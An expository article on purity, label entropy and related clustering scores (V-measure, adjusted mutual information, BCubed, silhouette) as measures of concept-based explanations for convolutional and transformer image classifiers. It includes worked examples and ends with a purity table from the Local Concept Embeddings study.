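# Purity and label entropy as measures of concept-based explanations of convolutional networks

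## Concept-based explanations and what a quality score is asked to show

A concept-based explanation describes what an image classifier has learned in terms of visual patterns that people can recognise, such as a wheel, a patch of sky or a striped texture. To find these patterns, researchers usually record the values that a trained network computes internally for many pieces of images, then group the pieces with similar values. Each group is a candidate concept. Purity is the share of a group's members that carry its most common label, and label entropy measures how mixed the labels are. A group in which every member has the same label has a purity of 1 and an entropy of 0.

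Concept-based methods came after heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most influence a classifier's output. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) discuss a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a shovel. The heatmap did not explain the mistake, but their analysis traced it to two patterns, "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in pictures of people with shovels. This explanation is plausible, but plausible explanations of networks can be false, so researchers want some measure of how good an explanation is.

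### From image to class score

A convolutional network is a neural network that processes an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, over it. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The results for all positions form a new grid, the filter's activation map. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the network makes fewer errors.

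*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the layer sizes of an early convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, in steps of two pixels. It then sets negative results to zero, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and evens out the contrast between maps. This leaves 96 activation maps of 55 by 55 numbers. Four more layers each process the previous layer's maps in much the same way, and the last produces 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every number in the layer below, combine these into scores for the classes. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

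Zeiler and Fergus also projected activations back into pixel space to see which patterns produced them. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. Their network is obsolete as a classifier, but its successors have the same general structure.

For purposes of explanation, researchers cut the network in two at a layer of their choice. Everything up to the cut is the feature extractor, *g*, and everything after it is the classifier, *h*. For an input image *x*, the network's output is

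f(x) = h(g(x)).

The numbers g(x) are the activations of *x* at that layer. Lambert, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering for Explainability*, cut a ResNet-50, a widely used network, after its last convolutional layer, where g(x) consists of 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 numbers. Fel and colleagues average each map over its positions, which reduces an image to one number per map. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, choose the layer just before the output because they want parts of objects, and earlier layers mostly yield edges and textures.

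### From activations to candidate concepts

Suppose that a researcher cuts photographs of trucks into patches and runs each patch through *g*, which, as a drastic simplification, returns only two numbers, one high for dark round shapes and the other high for smooth bright areas. A front wheel might come out as (0.9, 0.1), a rear wheel as (0.8, 0.2) and a piece of sky as (0.1, 0.9). The two wheels are about 0.14 apart, while the front wheel and the sky are about 1.13 apart, so a clustering algorithm will put the wheels in one group and the sky in another. It labels the groups only "cluster 1" and "cluster 2", and a person has to look at the patches and name them "wheel" and "sky". The procedure is the same with 2,048 numbers per patch, except that nobody knows beforehand what each number stands for.

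In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, an example of concept extraction, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) clustered segments of police-van photographs by their activations. The van's tyre and the police logo were among the groups that mattered most to the classifier's output. The researchers expected asphalt to form a coherent group too, because it appears in almost every such photograph, but it turned out to be unimportant for the classification.

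Lambert and colleagues work on one image at a time and cluster its 2,048 activation maps, so a concept is a set of maps with similar activity in similar places. Fel and colleagues, like Bhusal and colleagues, factorise the activations instead of clustering them. Each patch becomes a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, so it can contain several concepts in different amounts. Computing a purity for such a concept requires first deciding which patches belong to it.

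An older approach starts from concepts that the user supplies. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe its two standard forms. In Network Dissection, people outline objects, parts and textures in a set of images, and the researcher checks whether a given filter's strongest activations fall inside the outlines. With concept activation vectors, the user collects images of a concept such as stripes, along with unrelated images, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". Both methods start from named concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that users can therefore test only the concepts they think of. Their extraction method found that players' jerseys mattered more to a basketball classifier than the ball, which is the concept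 a user would probably think to test.

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that the groups produced by concept extraction may mean nothing to a person, and that somebody still has to name them by hand. They also found no agreed definition of "concept". One definition they cite requires a concept to be both interpretable by humans and important for the model's decision. The more common usage requires only that one can describe it in ordinary language. Under the stricter definition, a "sky" cluster that the classifier ignores is not a concept. The looser definition is more useful for judging scores because it leaves importance open until someone has tested it.

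### Three kinds of label

Purity and label entropy both need labels, and an image patch can have several. The class label is the class that the dataset assigns to the whole image, such as "truck", and each patch takes the label of its image. The concept label is a human annotation of what the patch itself shows, such as "wheel". The predicted label is the class that the network outputs, whether or not it is correct.

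Which of two clusters scores as purer can depend on whether purity is measured against concept labels or class labels. Suppose one cluster contains 100 patches of sky, each from a different photograph: 40 of trucks, 35 of buses and 25 of aeroplanes. Its purity is 1.00 against concept labels but 0.40 against class labels. If the network mistakes ten of the buses for trucks and classifies the rest correctly, the purity against predicted labels is 0.50. A second cluster contains 50 patches of wheels, 30 of sky and 20 of asphalt, all from photographs of trucks. Its purity is 0.50 against concept labels and 1.00 against class labels.

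Some procedures also fix the purity score in advance. Ghorbani and colleagues extract concepts from the images of one class at a time, so every cluster has a class purity of 1 whatever the algorithm does. Fel and colleagues select images by predicted label because they want to understand the model, not how people labelled the data. Their selection includes images the network misclassified, but it makes purity against the inherited predicted labels uninformative too. Purity against either kind of label is informative only when the researcher has pooled images from several classes.

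Concept labels avoid this problem but introduce another, because the people who assign them do not always agree. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an early study, used purity to compare network features with concepts that annotators had named, and the values varied between annotators. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) traces some impure clusters to objects labeled both "truck" and "car". In such cases, faulty annotation can lower the score even if the network has no fault.

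### Coherence, faithfulness and usefulness

When a cluster scores well, a reader might conclude that its members belong together, that the network relies on the pattern they share, or that seeing the cluster will help someone understand the network. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Coherence concerns only the members of the group. Ghorbani and colleagues require that examples of a concept resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. To test this, they showed 30 participants six images at a time and asked them to pick out the one that did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for extracted concepts and 97% of the time for human-labelled concepts. Purity and label entropy relate most directly to coherence, using agreement in labels in place of participants' judgment.

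Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes and uses for its output. The two-number example shows that an explanation can be coherent without being faithful. If *h* computes the truck score as three times the first number plus zero times the second, the sky patches still form a tight cluster, but setting their second number to zero does not change any score. The clustering algorithm used only g(x), while the cluster's effect on the output depends on the weights in *h*. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar mismatch in a real network when they moved a grey square across a photograph of a car. The strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

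Bhusal and colleagues argue that three well-known extraction methods, ACE, ICE and CRAFT, build their concepts from the activations without regard to the classifier, so the results may look sensible and still misrepresent the model's reasoning. The criticism is fair for the extraction step, but ACE and CRAFT do estimate how much each concept affects the output once they have extracted it. That estimate is a separate calculation, and a good cluster score cannot replace it.

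Lambert and colleagues calculate the quality and importance of clusters separately. They measure quality by how compact and well separated the clusters are, which needs no labels. To measure importance, they set all the activations in a cluster to zero and record the percentage by which the probability of the target class falls. In one photograph of a garbage truck, the clusters covering the chassis, the driver's compartment and the container had importances of about 46, 33 and 16. Another cluster mixed the truck with its surroundings. When they split it up, the part on the truck had an importance of 12.7, and the two parts on the surroundings had importances of 0.2 and 1.1.

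Even a direct test of faithfulness requires choosing what "faithfulness" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight existing measures and argues that the term does not fully specify the relation between a model and its explanation. Anyone who claims that a concept is faithful therefore needs to say which test they used.

An explanation is useful if it helps a person do a task. In the test used by Fel and colleagues, participants study a small set of images together with the network's outputs and the explanations, and then try to predict the network's output on new images. CRAFT's explanations helped significantly in two of the three scenarios, but the same method showed no such benefit in the third. An explanation can also be easy to understand without being useful in this sense. For example, a person may recognise "sky"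 at once but be no better at predicting when the network will output "truck".

### Why authors want a number without a user study

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish evaluation by experts on a real task, evaluation by lay people on a simplified task, and evaluation by a formal proxy with no people involved. Purity and label entropy are proxies of this last kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies attractive because experiments on people take time and money and often need an ethics board's approval, which may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage.

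Scale is another reason to use a computed score instead of human judgements. Lambert and colleagues, who say they want to avoid a panel of evaluators, extracted five concepts from each of some 4,200 images, about 21,000 in all, and repeated this with four clustering algorithms and two ways of preparing the activations. The additional user studies in *ConEx* (2026), a recent method for concept-aware heatmaps, had 58 participants. In one task they matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidate explanations, judged whether each candidate was recognisable, and described the recognisable ones in a word or two. Running such a study for every setting of a clustering algorithm would be impractical. A computed score may also serve as a training target, a use that *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) anticipates for automated measures of interpretability.

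Most papers on explainable AI seem not to include a human study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. This figure is probably too low, because they looked for human studies only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases, such as "user interview", and would have missed a paper that described its experiment in other words. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five involved real users.

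People made the labels used to compute purity, but comparing clusters with those labels does not seem to count as validation with humans. An annotator who wrote "wheel" on a patch was describing the patch, and never saw the cluster or the explanation. Suh and colleagues considered comparisons of this kind and did not count them as validation with humans either.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies but think they are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that they track what they are supposed to track. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) follows this approach. It uses four automatic measures of how interpretable a network's concepts are, and its user studies compared three of them (clarity, similarity, and whether a concept's examples mix several meanings) with participants' judgements.

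## How purity and label entropy are calculated

Purity and label entropy both use a table of counts, with a row for each cluster and a column for each label. Suppose an algorithm has sorted n image patches into K clusters, and the patches carry m different labels. Let n(k) be the number of patches in cluster k, and n(k, c) the number of those that carry label c. Both measures depend only on these counts, so the network's output is not used unless the network predicted the labels.

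### One cluster

As a formula, the purity of cluster k is

P(k) = max over c of n(k, c) / n(k).

Label entropy uses the shares of all the labels. If p(c) = n(k, c) / n(k), then

H(k) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the labels and a label with a share of zero adds nothing. An even division between two labels gives 1, and an even division among four gives 2. The unit is the bit, and the entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that one needs, on average, to find out the label of a randomly drawn member. With natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, every value shrinks to 0.69 times its size, so a reader needs to know the base before comparing entropies from two papers.

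Zhao and Karypis (2001), in *Criterion Functions for Document Clustering*, used these formulas to compare ways of grouping documents by topic, but they also divided the entropy by log m, the largest value it can take with m labels. The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the base of the logarithm, but it does depend on m. A cluster with six patches of one label and four of another has a normalised entropy of 0.97 if the dataset has two labels, 0.42 if it has five, and 0.10 if it has 1,000, as ImageNet does. When a dataset has many labels, a cluster split almost evenly between two of them can therefore have a low normalised entropy, which would usually suggest a good cluster.

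Here are three clusters of ten patches each, from a dataset with five labels:

| Counts per label | Purity | Entropy (bits) | Entropy divided by log₂ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

In the top row, the label with a share of 0.6 adds 0.44 bits and the one with a share of 0.4 adds 0.53. In the middle row, the main label again adds 0.44, and each of the four stray patches adds 0.33. The two clusters have the same purity because purity ignores how the minority is divided among labels.

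The (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) cluster has lower purity than the (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) cluster but also lower entropy, so the two measures rank the pair in opposite orders. Which ranking is better depends on the reader's purpose. If each cluster is named after its main label, the name describes more patches correctly in the (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) cluster. But the (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) cluster is more useful for finding out what the algorithm has mixed up. If it contains wheels and headlights, for example, the network may represent both as round shapes.

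Purity does put limits on the entropy. To find the label of a random member, one can ask first whether it is the most common label, which has the share p. The answer is worth h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits. This quantity is the binary entropy, and it has nothing to do with the classifier *h*. If the answer is no, which happens with probability 1−p, there are m−1 labels left, and the remaining uncertainty is greatest when they are equally common. The highest entropy possible at purity p is therefore

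h(p) + (1−p) log₂(m−1).

For p = 0.6 and m = 5, this comes to 0.97 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.77 bits, which is the entropy of the (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) cluster. For any purity p of 0.5 or more, the lowest possible entropy is h(p), which occurs when the whole minority has the same label, as in the (6, 4, 0, 0, 0) cluster. The gap between these limits grows with the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, a cluster with a purity of 0.6 can have any entropy from 0.97 to about 4.96 bits. With two labels, the limits are equal, and purity and entropy always rank clusters in the same order.

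The disagreement between purity and entropy may matter less when they are averaged over many clusters. Zhao and Karypis compared eight clustering criteria on 15 document collections and found much the same ranking with either measure. The three worst criteria were 19% to 35% worse than the best by entropy, but only 8% to 15% worse by purity.

### A whole clustering

To score a whole clustering, researchers usually weight each cluster by its size:

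Purity = Σ [n(k)/n] P(k) = (1/n) Σ max over c of n(k, c)

Entropy = Σ [n(k)/n] H(k).

If each cluster is named after its most common label, the second form of the purity formula gives the share of all items that are named correctly. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a section of a textbook on information retrieval, works through an example with 17 documents in three clusters. The most common classes have 5, 4 and 3 members in their clusters, so the purity is 12/17, or 0.71.

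The alternative is to average the clusters' purities without weights. This makes little difference in the textbook's example, where the clusters have 6, 6 and 5 members and the unweighted average is 0.70, but it matters a great deal when sizes are uneven. Suppose one cluster contains 910 patches and has a purity of 0.5, while nine others contain ten patches each and have a purity of 1. The weighted purity is 0.545 and the unweighted purity is 0.95. Weighted purity is the probability that a randomly chosen patch has the majority label of its cluster. A user who browses a list of concepts may care more about the unweighted average, which is the expected purity of a randomly chosen concept, but it barely reflects the large cluster that holds most of the patches.

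Large clusters can also receive too much weight. In *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026) examined a common score for systems that find recurring words in speech recordings, which averages the differences between all pairs of items that share a cluster. A cluster of ten items has 45 such pairs and a cluster of four has 6, so the larger cluster counts 7.5 times as much although it is only 2.5 times as big. They proposed returning to weights proportional to cluster size. For single features of a network, some researchers instead weight each image by how strongly it activates the feature.

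### Why more clusters give better scores

Splitting a cluster never lowers the size-weighted purity. Suppose the most common label in a cluster has M members, and the cluster is split in any way into parts A and B. In each part, the most common label has at least as many members as the original cluster's most common label has there, so the counts of the most common labels in A and B add up to at least M.

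Splitting a cluster into A and B never raises the weighted entropy. The label shares in the original cluster are the weighted average of the shares in A and B, and the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. The weighted entropy stays the same only if both parts have the same mixture of labels as the original.

Splitting a cluster can lower the entropy without changing the purity. If a (6, 4) cluster splits into (4, 2) and (2, 2), the purity stays at 0.6, but the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.95 bits. These results don't hold for unweighted averages, where a split can lower the purity. With one pure cluster and one (5, 5) cluster, the unweighted purity is 0.75. If the mixed cluster splits into (3, 3) and (2, 2), the unweighted purity drops to 0.67, although the weighted purity is unchanged.

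Repeated splitting ends with every patch in its own cluster. Each of these clusters has a purity of 1 and an entropy of 0, so the clustering receives a perfect score even though it has grouped nothing. Splitting inflates purity well before that point. If the labels were assigned by coin flip, regardless of the images, the expected purity would be about 0.54 for clusters of 100 patches, 0.62 for clusters of ten, 0.69 for clusters of four and 0.75 for pairs. If a paper reports a purity of 0.69 without the cluster sizes, readers can't tell whether the result is better than chance.

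Real algorithms usually compute a new clustering for each value of K instead of splitting the old clusters, so their scores may not improve every time K increases. In Zhao and Karypis's results, the scores mostly do improve. On a collection of news articles with 44 classes, one of the better criteria reached purities of 0.24, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.42 with 5, 10, 15 and 20 clusters. On a different collection, the purity for another criterion fell from 0.88 with 15 clusters to 0.85 with 20.

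Grace and Desikan (2014), in *Experimental Estimation of Number of Clusters Based on Cluster Quality*, tried to use this dependence to choose K. They clustered about 7,100 abstracts from four sources and increased K until purity and entropy levelled off. With one criterion, purity was 0.940 at both 25 and 50 clusters, while normalised entropy fell from 0.143 to 0.132, an improvement that purity did not show. They concluded that even large datasets need no more than 50 clusters. A single collection with four classes cannot support such a general rule, and a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes would probably need many more than 50 concepts.

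### Class balance and the choice of labels

The purity of a clustering is never lower than the share of the most common label in the dataset. If 90% of the patches show sky, a single cluster containing every patch has a purity of 0.9. Any other clustering splits this cluster, and splitting never lowers the purity, so even a random clustering has a purity of at least 0.9. If there are only two labels, the entropy of the clustering likewise cannot exceed 0.47 bits.

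Stanford NLP gives 0 as the lower bound of purity, but purity can come close to 0 only when there are very many classes. In its example, the largest class has 8 of the 17 documents, so purity cannot fall below 0.47, which makes the score of 0.71 less impressive.

Purity is also limited to less than 1 when there are fewer clusters than labels. It counts only the most common label in each cluster, so with K clusters it cannot exceed the combined share of the K most common labels. This partly explains the low purity of 0.24 in the collection with 44 classes, where five clusters can represent only five classes.

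How finely annotators divide the labels also affects the score. Two of the collections that Zhao and Karypis used contain the same 2,340 web pages, but one has 20 classes and the other 6. With five clusters, the same criterion scored 0.49 on the 20-class version and 0.83 on the 6-class version. With twenty clusters, it scored 0.70 and 0.92. The same should hold for image concepts. For example, a cluster of car wheels and lorry wheels is pure if the annotators labelled them all "wheel", but impure if they distinguished the two.

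Purity also ignores how similar labels are. A lorry wheel in a group of car wheels lowers the score as much as a cloud would. Malan and colleagues raise this objection for speech, where "cat" and "cats" would count as completely different words. Their scores give partial credit for similar sequences of sounds. A comparable score for images would need some measure of how similar two labels are.

### Correcting for cluster count and chance

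The simplest remedy is to compare methods only at the same K. This removes the most obvious advantage, but ten clusters could still be nine tiny pure ones and a huge mixed one, so a fair comparison also needs the cluster sizes. Methods can also be compared over a range of cluster counts. In *Changing topic bias in biomedical science maps*, Bascur, Costas and Verberne (2024) judged how well maps of scientific papers separate topics, using nearly 3,000 clusterings with several cluster sizes. Small clusters tend to contain fewer papers from outside a topic, and large clusters tend to keep a topic together, so a result at one size could favour either quality. Some studies of image classifiers similarly average homogeneity, an entropy-based score explained below, over several cluster counts.

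A shuffled-label baseline measures the effect of chance directly. The researcher keeps the clusters as they are, redistributes the labels among the patches at random, and computes the purity again. Many repetitions give the average purity that clusters of these sizes reach by luck. One can then rescale the observed score:

(observed purity − chance purity) / (1 − chance purity).

The result is 0 when purity is at chance level and 1 when the clusters are perfectly pure. If every cluster contains a single patch, chance purity is also 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, which is reasonable because such a clustering provides no evidence either way. When the labels are class labels, the shuffle has to keep all patches from one photograph together. These patches share a label and often look alike, so they tend to land in the same cluster for reasons unrelated to the class. Shuffling them separately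 would make the chance level too low and the rescaled score too high.

Inverse purity exchanges the roles of clusters and labels. For each label, one finds the largest number of its members in any one cluster, then adds up these numbers and divides by n. A single cluster containing everything has an inverse purity of 1, while n singletons have one of only m/n. Using purity and inverse purity together therefore reveals both extremes.

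Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, built a similar pair of scores from entropies. Let H(C) be the entropy of the labels in the whole dataset, and H(C|K) the size-weighted label entropy of the clusters. Then

homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C).

This is the share of the uncertainty about the labels that disappears once one knows the cluster. Dividing by H(C) instead of log m corrects for unequal class sizes. If 90% of the patches are sky and each cluster has the same proportion, the purity is 0.9 but the homogeneity is 0. For completeness, the clusters and labels change places:

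completeness = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K).

Here H(K) is the entropy of the cluster sizes, and H(K|C) is the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once one knows the label. Completeness is 1 if all members of each label are in one cluster. By definition, homogeneity is also 1 if there is only one label, and completeness is 1 if there is only one cluster. V-measure combines the two:

V = (1+β) × homogeneity × completeness / (β × homogeneity + completeness).

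With β = 1, V is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, and a larger β gives more weight to completeness. An example from Rosenberg and Hirschberg has three classes of five items and three clusters of five, each with three members of its main class, so the purity is 0.6. V is 0.14 if the other two items in each cluster come from two different classes, and 0.39 if they come from the same class. This is the same difference as between (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (6, 4, 0, 0, 0) above.

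V-measure always lies between 0 and 1, but the score of a worthless clustering varies. If each of n items has its own cluster and the m labels are equally common, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is log m / log n. For 1,000 items, V is 0.38 with five labels and 0.95 with 500. Rosenberg and Hirschberg recommend the measure for comparisons across any number of clusters or classes. That recommendation seems too broad when clusters are small or there are many labels.

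Adjusted mutual information subtracts the chance level. The mutual information I = H(C) − H(C|K) is the number of bits that the clusters reveal about the labels. Let E[I] be its average over random assignments with the same cluster sizes and label counts. One common version is

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(C), H(K)) − E[I]).

Adjusted mutual information is 0 on average for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. Singleton clusters score 0 because their mutual information with the labels, I, equals H(C) even when the labels are shuffled, so I equals E[I].

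The table applies these scores to 100 patches, of which 50 show wheels and 50 show sky. The chance-corrected values are approximate.

| Clustering | Purity | Purity rescaled for chance | Inverse purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | V (β = 1) | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters, (40, 10) and (10, 40) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
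| Ten pure clusters of ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 100 singletons | 1.00 | undefined | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0 |

V gives the singletons almost the same score as two clusters in which 80% of the patches are correctly placed. AMI corrects this, but it gives those two clusters almost the same score as ten perfectly pure ones. The ten pure clusters may well be better for explaining a network, because they could correspond to finer concepts, such as spoked wheels and solid wheels, for which the annotators had no separate labels.

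The objection is stronger for class labels. An explanation of how a network recognises trucks ought to contain several concepts, such as the wheels, the cab and the container. Completeness, inverse purity and AMI all go down when patches from truck photographs are in several clusters, even though concept extraction is supposed to separate them. Purity or homogeneity with a shuffled-label baseline therefore seems more appropriate for class labels. The two-sided scores make more sense with concept labels, provided the labels are about as fine-grained as the concepts one hopes to find.

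### Formal requirements

Another way to judge a measure is to write down cases in which one clustering is clearly better than another, and check whether the measure agrees. Malan and colleagues use four such requirements from the literature on clustering:

- Homogeneity: separating a mixed cluster into one cluster per label should improve the score.
- Completeness: merging two clusters that contain only the same label should improve it.
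- Rag bag: an item with a new label should do less harm in a cluster that is already mixed than in a clean one.
- Size versus quality: a few errors in a large class should cost less than many errors in small classes.

Purity alone meets only the homogeneity requirement. It fails on completeness because merging two pure clusters of wheels leaves it at 1. It also fails on size versus quality, because splitting a single wheel from a large pure cluster and cutting many small pure clusters in half both leave it at 1.

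In an example of the rag-bag case, one cluster contains four wheels and another contains four patches with four different labels. A patch with a new label is added to one of them. The purity is 5/9 whichever cluster it joins, because the majorities have 4 and 1 members either way. Weighted entropy also doesn't distinguish the two placements, since the entropy multiplied by the cluster size rises by 3.61 bits in both.

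According to Malan and colleagues, adding inverse purity meets the size-versus-quality requirement but not completeness. Inverse purity considers only the largest piece of each class, so if a class is split into pieces of 5, 2 and 1 items, joining the two smaller pieces doesn't change the score. V-measure meets every requirement except the rag bag, which the scores that Malan and colleagues propose also fail to meet.

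BCubed precision does meet the rag bag requirement. For each item, one takes the share of its cluster that has the same label, counting the item itself, and then averages these shares over all items. In the example, this gives 0.49 if the new patch joins the wheels and 0.56 if it joins the mixed cluster. The requirement is probably sensible for concept-based explanations, because people looking through a list of concepts can skip a cluster of miscellaneous patches but may be misled by a wheel cluster with odd members.

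All these requirements assume that each item has one label and belongs to one cluster. Bascur and colleagues point out that a paper on two topics still has to go into a single cluster, so no map can be perfect for every topic. A patch that shows both a wheel and asphalt raises the same problem. Methods that allow a patch to belong to several concepts avoid it, but they create new ways to score well. Putting all 100 patches from the table into one big cluster, and each of them into a singleton as well, gives a weighted purity of 0.75 and an inverse purity of 1. A method may also leave some patches out. Purity is calculated only from clustered patches, so omitting the difficult ones raises it. A purity score is therefore hard to judge without the coverage, the share of the data that the concepts include.

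### Scores that need no labels

The course slides *Clustering Evaluation* distinguish external measures, which compare clusters with known labels, from internal measures, which use only the data. The measures above are all external. The silhouette is a well-known internal measure. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

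s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Values near 1 mean the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative values mean another cluster is closer. In the earlier example with two activation values per patch, the front wheel is 0.14 from the rear wheel and 1.13 from the patch of sky, so its silhouette is about 0.87. An item that is alone in its cluster has a silhouette of 0 by convention.

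Internal scores, such as those of Lambert and colleagues, avoid the work and errors of annotation. However, a good cluster can mean different things. As *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* notes, clusters with clear gaps between them can still have members that are far apart, which is acceptable only for some purposes. The silhouette combines closeness and separation in one number, so a low score may not show which of the two is poor. It also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying one activation by ten changes the distances and hence the silhouette, but not the purity of the same clusters.

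Internal and external scores can disagree. If a network's activations at some layer depend mainly on lighting, patches from day and night photographs can form two tight, distant clusters with silhouettes near 1. If each cluster contains as many patches of wheels as of sky, the purity against these two labels is 0.5. The clusters still describe the activations well, but "wheel" and "sky" are the wrong names for them. Labels for day and night would give a purity of 1. Stanford NLP warns that good internal scores, such as a high silhouette, do not necessarily translate into good results in an application. For search results, it suggests measuring how long users take to find an answer.

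## Purity against annotated concepts: Local Concept Embeddings

Purity can also be used to evaluate a network instead of a set of clusters. If people have already outlined the bicycles and motorcycles in a collection of photographs, a researcher can check whether the network's activations separate the two. Low purity means that they separate them poorly. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade use purity this way in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, first released in 2023 and since accepted by the International Journal of Computer Vision. Their concepts are whole objects, such as "bus" or "cat", that annotators have marked pixel by pixel, so nobody has to name the clusters afterwards.

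### One vector for each image and concept

The method takes a photograph, the outline of an object in it, and the activation maps of one layer. It gives each map a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum of the maps resembles the outline. The resulting vector of weights is a local concept embedding. A layer with 256 maps gives a vector of 256 weights.

In the earlier two-number example, a wheel was represented as (0.9, 0.1) and a piece of sky as (0.1, 0.9). With weights of 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 0.8 for the wheel and −0.8 for the sky. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, turns these into 0.69 and 0.31. Everything above 0.5 counts as part of the object, so these weights reproduce the outline of the wheel.

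Mikriukov and colleagues scale the maps and the outline to 100 by 100 pixels, start with all weights at zero and adjust them over 50 rounds. If the object fills a tenth of the picture, each of its pixels counts nine times as much as a background pixel, so the background doesn't outweigh small objects.

The method adapts *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which fitted a single vector per concept to all the images at once. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several filters and that one filter often helps to encode several concepts. Local vectors preserve the variants of a concept that a single vector averages over. When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered only the vectors for "car", they found separate groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars in two object detectors, and for near and mid-distance cars in four classifiers.

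A local vector also depends on the object's surroundings, because it only has to separate the object from the rest of one photograph. For a cat on a sofa, the weights might represent "fluffy minus sofa", and for a cat beside a dog, "fluffy minus dog". This makes the vectors useful for finding similar scenes, but it also makes purity harder to interpret.

### Clustering the vectors

Mikriukov and colleagues look for confusion between concepts by clustering the vectors of all concepts together and measuring how mixed the clusters are. Their Definitions 3 and 4 are the single-cluster purity and the size-weighted purity of the previous section, applied to weight vectors labelled by concept.

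The clusters come from Ward's method, which starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. This produces a tree with single vectors at the tips and the whole set at the root. An algorithm then goes down the tree from the root. It accepts a branch as a cluster if the branch's purity exceeds 0.8 or if it holds fewer than 5% of the vectors, and otherwise checks the two branches below it.

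The method therefore uses the concept labels to help choose the clusters and then to score them. Suppose the tree contains a branch of 100 zebras and another of 50 cats and 50 dogs. A cut into three clusters that ignores the labels might separate near zebras from distant ones and leave the cats with the dogs, for a purity of 0.75. The label-guided cut keeps the zebras together and separates the cats from the dogs, for a purity of 1. Comparisons between networks remain reasonable because the algorithm treats every network alike, but the absolute purity values are probably higher than they would be if the cut ignored the labels and produced the same number of clusters.

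### Purity in six networks

Three of the six networks are convolutional: the classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, and the detector YOLOv5, which also draws a box around each object. The other three are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, and updates these lists with information from other patches. ViT and SWIN are classifiers of this kind. The detector DETR passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer, and its middle layer in the table below belongs to the convolutional part. To treat transformers like convolutional networks, Mikriukov and colleagues put the patches back in their original positions, producing grids of numbers that resemble activation maps.

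The photographs come from the validation sets of two public collections. From MS COCO they took 19 concepts (people, vehicles and animals), with 3,212 outlines in 2,382 images. PASCAL VOC supplied 20 concepts, including some household objects, with 2,147 outlines in 1,449 images. Each purity value is an average over 50 random samples:

| Network | COCO, middle | COCO, deep | COCO, last | VOC, middle | VOC, deep | VOC, last |
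|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional classifier) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional classifier) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| YOLOv5 (convolutional detector) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ViT (transformer classifier) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| SWIN (transformer classifier) | – | 0.46 | 0.61 | – | 0.55 | 0.72 |
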